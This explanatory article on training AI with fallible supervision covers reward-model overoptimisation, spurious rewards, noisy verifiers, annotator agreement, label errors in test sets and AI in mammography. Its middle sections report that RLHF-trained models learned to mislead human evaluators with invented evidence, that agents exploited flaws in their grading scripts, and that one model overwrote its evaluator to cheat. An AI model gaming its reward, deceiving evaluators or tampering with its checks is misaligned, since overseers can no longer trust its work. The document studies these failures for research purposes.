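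A model trained on inconsistent judgements can beat the demonstrations it started from. It is less clear whether this model beat its judges. The demonstrations were summaries of a line or two that Reddit users had added to their own posts, and the judges never had to write any. The team could not afford an equally large set of careful human summaries for comparison. Summaries were also counted as better when the judges preferred them, which is what the reward model had learned to predict.

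### How optimisation changes the role of error

A model that learns to label cases can average out a judge's random errors. But when a model is trained on the judge's scores of its own output, training rewards whatever scores highest, and an output can score highest because it is good or because the judge overrates it.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question, and a judge scores each one. The answers' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds random error of the same size. The top score will be about 3.5 on average, but the answer that gets it will have a true quality of only about 1.8. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

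expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Half of the winning answer's high score is due to luck, but choosing from more answers still helps. The winner among 1,000 has an expected quality of about 2.3. If all errors were like this, a developer would gain less than expected from optimising harder but would never lose by it.

Now suppose the judge has a blind spot. Each answer has a 10% chance of being correct and a 0.5% chance of being wrong but backed by an invented statistic. The judge gives the highest scores to answers with invented statistics, then to correct answers, then to everything else. This is what happens when the developer keeps the top-scoring answer:

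| Answers to choose from | Winner is correct | Winner has an invented statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 62% | 5% |
| 30 | 82% | 14% |
| 100 | 61% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

This judge would be an excellent labeller, since she misjudges only one answer in 200. Her scores are a useful optimisation target up to about 30 answers, but nearly worthless at 1,000. The scores would keep rising throughout, so a developer who watched only them would not notice their usefulness falling.

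Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without anyone picking from a list. Each time an invented statistic earns a high score, the model becomes more likely to invent another. It can't learn to exploit purely random errors in people's judgements, because nothing it writes makes them more likely. But a reward model can learn the wrong lesson from random errors in the comparisons it was trained on, and it normally gives the same text the same score every time. Random errors can therefore become a fixed error that the model being trained can learn to exploit.

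### True quality rises, then falls

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that labellers liked summaries more after light optimisation against an early reward model, but less after heavier optimisation. Eventually, the reward model's scores rose as the labellers' approval fell.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used most of its 100,000 labelled comparisons to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised against the smaller models, by reinforcement learning or by choosing the best of up to 60,000 answers, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

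They describe the curves in terms of a distance d, the square root of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started (measured by KL divergence). The gold score is approximately

- d(α − βd) for choosing the best of n answers
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α sets the early gain and β the later damage. In the best-of-n case, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at α/β.

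The gold model always preferred the answer with the higher gold score, so the comparisons contained no mistakes. The fall came entirely from what the small models failed to learn. Perfectly accurate human judges would not be enough to prevent the problem, and faulty ones add their own errors. This makes the poor results from reward models with weak supervisors more worrying.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not improve the best result at a given distance from that model. The penalty worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that these findings about the penalty may depend on their settings.

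Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model played the judge, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no reliable gain and may do harm. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%. The same form held when they added random noise to the comparisons.

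### Evaluators who approve more and judge worse

In those experiments, a small reward model gave the trained model's outputs scores that were too high, but a better judge could still see the decline. The problem would be worse if training on a stand-in for human judgement produced outputs that fooled people too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this on two tasks with known answers.

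In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The team trained it separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model of similar size wrote programs. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the study's human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

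Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
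| Questions, general reward | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after the model's training than before. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly more time on the programs after it, so they hadn't become careless.

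After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote, even when they passed fewer tests in the full set than before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

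The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators might have caught more mistakes with more time. But chatbot users often spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

More recent experiments mostly use AI judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, some judges approved answers that consisted only of a single symbol or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". On average across such answers, Llama-3-70B wrongly gave approval 81% of the time, GPT-4o 15% and o1 6%. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became that opening phrase.

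Using judges that reason before they answer does not fully solve the problem. In another study in the survey, models trained against such judges produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used to check the results, which, like the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, had not supplied the training reward. The models won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

### The dispute over random rewards

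In mathematics, developers can train a model without a human judge by rewarding it when its final answer matches an answer key. They call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In the usual version, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that rewards hardly needed to be correct to improve one model's maths score. Correct rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, assigning rewards at random by 21.4, and rewarding any answer in the right format by 13.8. Spurious rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, so these results do not show that fallible supervision scarcely matters in general.

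Shao and colleagues trace the gain to a limit on how much each update can change the model. Suppose each update can raise a word's probability by at most a fifth. A word at 50% hits the limit at 60%, while a word at 85% never hits it, because a fifth more would be over 100%. So even random updates can favour what the model already tends to do. This model often worked through problems by writing code it couldn't run, and random rewards increased the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%.

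In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation: the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test released after the model, the figure was 0%. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

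They also found that the untrained model scored higher without the standard chat formatting, and that much of the original improvement only brought the model up to that score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection. They compared the starting scores in this and other papers with official or standardised results for the same models and found discrepancies, which can make the gains from training look larger than they are.

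Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They calculate that the limit on updates is too weak to teach a model anything by itself, and find that it mainly makes outputs less varied, which helps only sometimes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of text. The outcome depended strongly on whether the string followed an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models showed the same pattern. On this account, the prompt brings out useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

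The explanations differ on the mechanism, but in all of them the improvement comes from what the model had before training. None gives reason to think a model can learn something new from rewards that carry no information.

### How much noise such training can stand

To test the effect of rewards that are sometimes wrong, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and flipped the test results for a random share of the groups of attempts. With no results flipped, the model scored 0.890. The score stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups flipped and within about two at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. There were only 90 test problems, so the true losses could be several points larger.

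As with random errors in labels, reversing a share p of the results, if p is below one half, only weakens the average push towards better programs, by a factor of 1−2p. When wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections have different rates, the factor is

J = 1 − rate of wrongful approval − rate of wrongful rejection

Gupta and Joshi summarise a mathematical analysis from *Rate or Fate?* (2026), in which a model learns more slowly as J shrinks, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Coding experiments matched these results, although wrongful approvals did more harm than wrongful rejections at the same J.

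The result changed when a real, fallible judge replaced the random flips. A 4-billion-parameter model predicted whether each program would pass, without running it, and the model trained on its predictions peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the peak was 0.871. These were single runs, and the two judges differed in both how often they erred and the kinds of errors they made.

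Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenge the optimistic results. They checked the "incorrect" answers that Shao and colleagues had used as rewards and found that at least 16% were correct, either because the problem had more than one right answer or because the checking program failed to recognise an equivalent one. After they removed these, training on wrong answers left the model about 9% less accurate on MATH-500 than training on correct ones, and no more accurate than rewarding the format alone. Training on randomly chosen numbers as answers left it less accurate than no training did.

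They also tested real human mistakes, using a dataset that pairs English questions with database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 examples by hand. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Most of this conflict arises because the two teams studied different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model was given a problem, so the errors could cancel out. A wrong answer in an answer key causes the same misjudgement every time. In Zhu and Kang's maths data, the wrong answers had also come from the model they were training, so it already tended to give them.

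Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that how often a reward is wrong matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one experiment they describe, the reward wrongly approved any answer containing the word "python", and the model solved only 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with correct rewards. When the trick worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

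### Program tests and proof checkers

Measuring the length of a proposed route through fifty cities is much easier than finding a short one. When an answer is this much easier to check than to find, a program can judge it, and the program is no less accurate when no person could have produced the answer. Developers can run code against tests, or have a proof checker such as Lean verify every step of a mathematical proof. A model trained on rewards from such checks can surpass everyone who helped to build it. This doesn't show that models can learn to be right from people who are often wrong, because the training doesn't use anyone's opinion of the model's answers.

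People's mistakes can still enter training through the checks they write. According to Gupta and Joshi, when researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to 80 times their original number, models' scores fell by as much as 19% to 29%. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. A proof checker leaves less room for mistakes. Lean, for example, guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person or a model has to translate the problem into that statement and may get it wrong.

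Checkers can also be too strict. In an audit of 226,000 maths answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct, often in a format or notation that the rules didn't cover. These mistakes slow learning, but they don't usually reward bad behaviour.

When thirteen frontier models worked as agents, they exploited flaws in the scripts that graded them in up to 22.3% of cases, depending on the model. Hardening the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of real success. In a more extreme experiment, a small model that could overwrite the program evaluating it ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems.

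A program can't check most of what people ask chatbots to do, such as give sound medical advice, write an insightful essay or make a wise plan. One substitute is to reward the answer the model gives most often. This can work well at first. In one study, 37% of these majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer seldom matches a wrong majority answer and so rightly goes unrewarded. Over long training, though, the model can become more certain of its mistakes. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% while the rewards kept rising.

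The other common substitute is a *rubric*, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. This brings fallible judgement back into training. When researchers used a weak judge with medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. But other judges, comparing whole answers without the rubric, still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the criteria had missed much of what makes a medical answer good.

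## How to tell whether a model has exceeded its supervisors

When supervisors also supply the test answers, a model's score measures how often it agrees with them, which can be quite different from how often it is right. For example, a moderator might take a sarcastic insult literally and label it harmless. If the test treats that label as the correct answer, a model that rightly labels the insult abusive loses a mark, while a model that copies the moderator's mistake gains one.

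### What agreement between annotators reveals

If annotators make independent errors, their agreement with one another reveals their accuracy, even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and two annotators are each right with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = q² + (1−q)²

Solving for q gives

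q = (1 + √(2A−1)) / 2

as long as the annotators are right more often than not. If they agree on 82% of cases, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8, and each is right 90% of the time.

Now score a model against one of these annotators. If the model is right with probability m, and its errors are independent of the annotator's, its score is mq + (1−m)(1−q):

| Model's accuracy | Score against one annotator |
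|---|---|
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% |

Here the annotators' agreement with one another is 82%. A model exactly as accurate as they are would also score 82%, and a model that scores higher is more accurate than they are. The agreement rate is therefore not the highest score a model could reach, though researchers often treat it that way.

*Learn2Agree* (2021) divides the model's average agreement with the annotators by their average agreement with one another, using kappa to correct for chance. A result above 1 means that the model beats the average annotator. The *discrepancy ratio*, a related measure from 2020, compares a model's disagreement with annotators to their disagreement with one another. Its developers tried it on two medical-imaging tasks and concluded that their models far exceeded the average expert and also beat the best one.

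Shared errors can reverse such results. Suppose a tenth of the cases are sarcastic insults that both annotators always get wrong, and on the rest they make independent mistakes about 11% of the time. They still agree on 82% of all cases, so the formula still gives an accuracy of 90%, but they are right on only about 80%. A perfect model scores 80% against either annotator, which is less than they score against each other, so it looks worse than they are. A model that repeats their mistake about sarcasm and gets everything else right scores 90%, which is what the formula predicts for a perfect model.

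Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, tested whether experts' errors are independent. Ten researchers judged the same 200 pairs of crystals, choosing the one with the more promising electronic structure in each pair. Okabe and colleagues compared these choices with those given by a numerical score. If two experts follow the score except for independent errors, and each departs from it 20% of the time, they should disagree with each other on 32% of the crystal pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Okabe and colleagues did this calculation for all 45 pairings of experts, using each expert's actual rate of departure from the score. In 44 of the pairings, the experts disagreed less than independent errors would predict, and the difficulty of some comparisons did not explain the gap.

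The experts departed from the score in the same direction. This could mean that they share a mistake, if the score is correct, or that they share a sound criterion that the score leaves out. Okabe and colleagues think the second explanation is right, and they point to two known compounds that the experts' criterion favours and the score would discard.

### Certifying a model without the right answers

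Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, try to show under weaker assumptions that a model beats the average annotator. They calculate the highest average accuracy the annotators could have and check whether the lowest accuracy the model could have is above it.

For the annotators, they assume that when one is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. The chance that two equally accurate annotators are both right is then at least q². They always agree when both are right, so A is at least q², and

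annotators' accuracy ≤ √A

With 82% agreement, the limit on annotator accuracy is 90.6%. It holds both for the annotators who were right 90% of the time and for those who were right 80%, because shared mistakes only raise agreement. When annotators differ in accuracy, the same reasoning limits their average accuracy.

The lower limit on the model's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the annotators' majority answer. This rate counts shared mistakes as correct, but it also counts the model as wrong when it is right and the majority isn't. Xu and colleagues assume that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. Under that assumption, the agreement rate can't overstate the model's accuracy.

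A model trained on the annotators' own labels may well break that assumption. For example, 101 moderators might all have the same record as the one who often took sarcasm literally, with otherwise independent errors. Any two of them would agree on 78.5% of comments, so the method puts their accuracy at no more than 88.6%, when it is actually 80%. A model that has learned their most common answers would be right on only 70% of comments but would match their majority on about 95%. Because 95% exceeds the 88.6% limit, the method would rate the model above the average moderator, even though its accuracy is ten percentage points lower.

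Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on generated images with known answers, asking ten online workers to name the most common colour or shape. Both assumptions held. When most workers were wrong about the shape, the stronger of two models was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. But the models had trained on other generated images, presumably with correct labels, so they had no human mistakes to copy.

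They then applied the method to published results on language tasks. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On 10,000 sentence pairs, the average annotator's accuracy was at most about 87.9%. A model called SemBERT agreed with the majority of annotators on 91.9%, enough to certify with over 99.9% confidence that it was more accurate than the average annotator. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the limit was 93.9% and the best model scored 97.1%, but with only 1,821 test cases the confidence was at most 62%. When the reviews had five possible ratings instead of two, no model passed the limit.

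That confidence covers only chance variation in the sample, not the risk that an assumption is false. Nobody could check the assumptions on these tasks because nobody had the correct answers. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few correct answers where possible. Even a sound certificate would show only that the model beats the average supervisor, which is usually the easiest of the four benchmarks to beat.

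### Wrong labels in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for mistakes in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged label, except in the two largest sets, where workers reviewed only a sample. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of sketches.

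About 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were wrong. Correcting them left the overall ranking of 34 image models largely unchanged, but almost reversed the ranking on the mislabelled images alone. There, NASNet, a large network, fell from 1st to 29th place, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the pattern in the wrong labels better, and so score higher on a test that contains the same pattern.

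Some of this reversal was inevitable, because a model that matches the wrong label on one of these images can't also match the right one. The test may also have favoured ResNets, since the algorithm used predictions from ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, to find the mistakes and suggest corrections. These images made up only about 3% of those with a clear answer, too few to affect the overall ranking. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if that share rose to about 9%.

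Correcting a test's answers requires rechecking those on which the model and the annotators agree as well as those on which they disagree, since both could be wrong when they agree. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked GPT-4o's disagreements with the annotators and found that the annotators had made the mistake in 13 of 31. Counting those 13 as correct would raise GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%, but the study warns against doing so because nobody had rechecked the cases on which GPT-4o and the annotators agreed.

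Medical researchers call this procedure *discrepant analysis*. As *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) describes it, a third test settles the cases on which two tests disagree, and researchers assume the two tests are correct wherever they agree. That assumption is especially misleading for a model trained on the annotators' labels. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of cases, including 8% of cases where it makes the same mistake as the annotators. Rechecking the disagreements will find only the other 2%, so the model will appear to be 98% accurate even if the rechecker never makes a mistake.

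Rechecking the cases where GPT-4o and the annotators disagree can show which is more accurate, since the cases where they agree add equally to both scores. GPT-4o was wrong in 18 of the 31 disagreements and the annotators in 13, so the annotators were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

To measure accuracy itself, someone also has to check a sample of the cases where the model and the labels agree. Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the algorithm had not flagged, and 16% had label problems. This raised their estimate of the share of pictures with label problems in the whole set from 6% to about 20%. Most of the newly found problems arose because a picture fitted two labels. Only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures had a clearly better label than the one given.

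### Expert panels

Experts who take their time and discuss their disagreements can provide a better answer key than a quick majority vote. Northcutt and colleagues' experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each picture, compared with five seconds for the online workers, and looked up categories they didn't know. At least two experts reviewed each picture, and they agreed on 77% of the pictures and settled the rest together. The experts accepted the algorithm's suggested label for 18% of the flagged pictures, compared with 25% for the workers on the same pictures, and decided that neither the suggested label nor the original one fitted for 11%, compared with 6%.

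A panel's decision can still depend on who is on it. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when two doctors disagree and a third decides, a different third doctor might have decided the other way. If only three in five doctors accept a finding, even a competent doctor will often disagree with the official answer, so a low score on such cases is weak evidence that a doctor or a model lacks skill.

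Discussion also doesn't help with something that nobody on the panel notices. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used British mammograms that two readers had examined. A panel settled disagreements and, at some sites, reviewed every suspected cancer. The second readers caught 46% of the invasive cancers diagnosed within 39 months, and the final decisions after the panel caught the same percentage. Most of the second readers could see what the first had decided, so their figure already reflects some pooling of opinions.

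### Later outcomes

Those later diagnoses are a better answer key, because they include cancers that the original readers missed. Kelly and colleagues used them to test a Google system on its own, on the mammograms of 115,973 women:

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Share the AI had flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
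| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The first human reader had flagged 43.7% of all these cancers. If the count had included only the cancers found at the original screening, the AI would have appeared to miss about 9% of them and to find none that the readers had missed. Its flags on about 280 other women who turned out to have cancer would have counted as false alarms.

Outcomes are also an imperfect standard for judging a model. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible at the original screening, so even a perfect reader might not catch them all. The AI flagged 6.5% of all women, so it would have flagged some future patients by chance, and it marked exactly the right place for only a little over half of the later cancers it caught. It also raised false alarms for 5.7% of women without cancer, compared with 4.8% for the first reader, and this higher rate accounts for some of its lead in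 finding cancers.

Outcomes are also known late. When Kelly and colleagues later ran the system alongside doctors at 12 sites, it flagged two to three times as many women as the first readers did. The researchers had to adjust it based on how often it flagged women, because they wouldn't know for years which women had cancer.

A randomised trial can compare ways of reading scans by patients' outcomes rather than by anyone's opinion of the scans. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial of 105,934 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, counting those diagnosed before the next screening as missed. Both groups had the same rate of false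 alarms. There were 1.55 missed cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is strong evidence that radiologists can do better with AI, but the trial did not test AI alone. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial that did, ScreenTrustCAD. In that trial, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (0.98 times as many, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

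A model that clearly outperforms radiologists has not necessarily exceeded its supervisors, because developers may have trained it on confirmed diagnoses, which are more reliable than radiologists' opinions.

### Why disagreement with the supervisor is not enough

A developer without outcomes or a panel can still measure how far a student's answers differ from its supervisor's. According to the misfit bound, a larger difference means a larger gain, but only if the student can express the truth. In Li and Cai's example, the student can't express the truth, and it gains in one possible world but loses in another.

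Each case has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The supervisor's answer is 2u + z + v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The truth is ½u + v in one of two possible worlds and −½u − v in the other.

To find a mean squared error, subtract the truth from the answer and add up the squares of the coefficients that remain:

| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
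|---|---|---|
| Supervisor minus truth | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's error | 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25 |
| Student minus truth | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's error | 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 1 = 8.25 |
| Student's gain | −1 | 3 |

Two worlds can have the same supervisor and the same student but different true labels. In both, the student leaves out one component of the supervisor's predictions, v, so the misfit between them is 1. In the first world the supervisor was right about v, so leaving it out makes the student worse than the supervisor. In the second the supervisor had v backwards, so leaving it out makes the student better. The two worlds are identical without the true labels, so no method that lacks those labels can guess correctly more than half the time in both whether the student improved on its supervisor.

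A second supervisor doesn't solve the problem. Li and Cai add one whose answer is −2u + z − v. Both supervisors' answers include z, which is unrelated to the truth in either world, and comparing the answers can't reveal this shared error.

A few true labels can. Write w for the supervisor's answer, s for the student's and t for the truth, with E for the average over all cases. Then

student's gain = E(w²) − E(s²) − 2E[t(w−s)]

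The first two terms, 6 and 5 here, can be calculated without true labels. To estimate the last term, the developer takes some cases with known answers, multiplies each true answer by the difference between the supervisor's and student's answers, and averages the results. The gain is the first term minus the second, minus twice this average. In the first world the average is 1, so the gain is 6 − 5 − 2 = −1. In the second it is −1, so the gain is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3.

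If these were the only two possibilities, a single correct label would be enough, because t(w−s) is always positive in the first world and always negative in the second. Real problems need more labels, and the number grows with the inverse square of the gain or loss to be detected, so an effect half as large takes four times as many. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 true labels were enough to tell whether students gained from each of 256 supervisors when every student left out the same thing, but 749 were needed when they left out unrelated things.

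A random sample of true labels can miss a rare kind of case. If one kind of sarcastic insult makes up 1% of comments, a random sample of 100 comments will contain no such insults 37% of the time. A developer who suspects that supervisors misjudge these comments can collect extra true labels for them, then weight those labels by how common the comments are in ordinary use.
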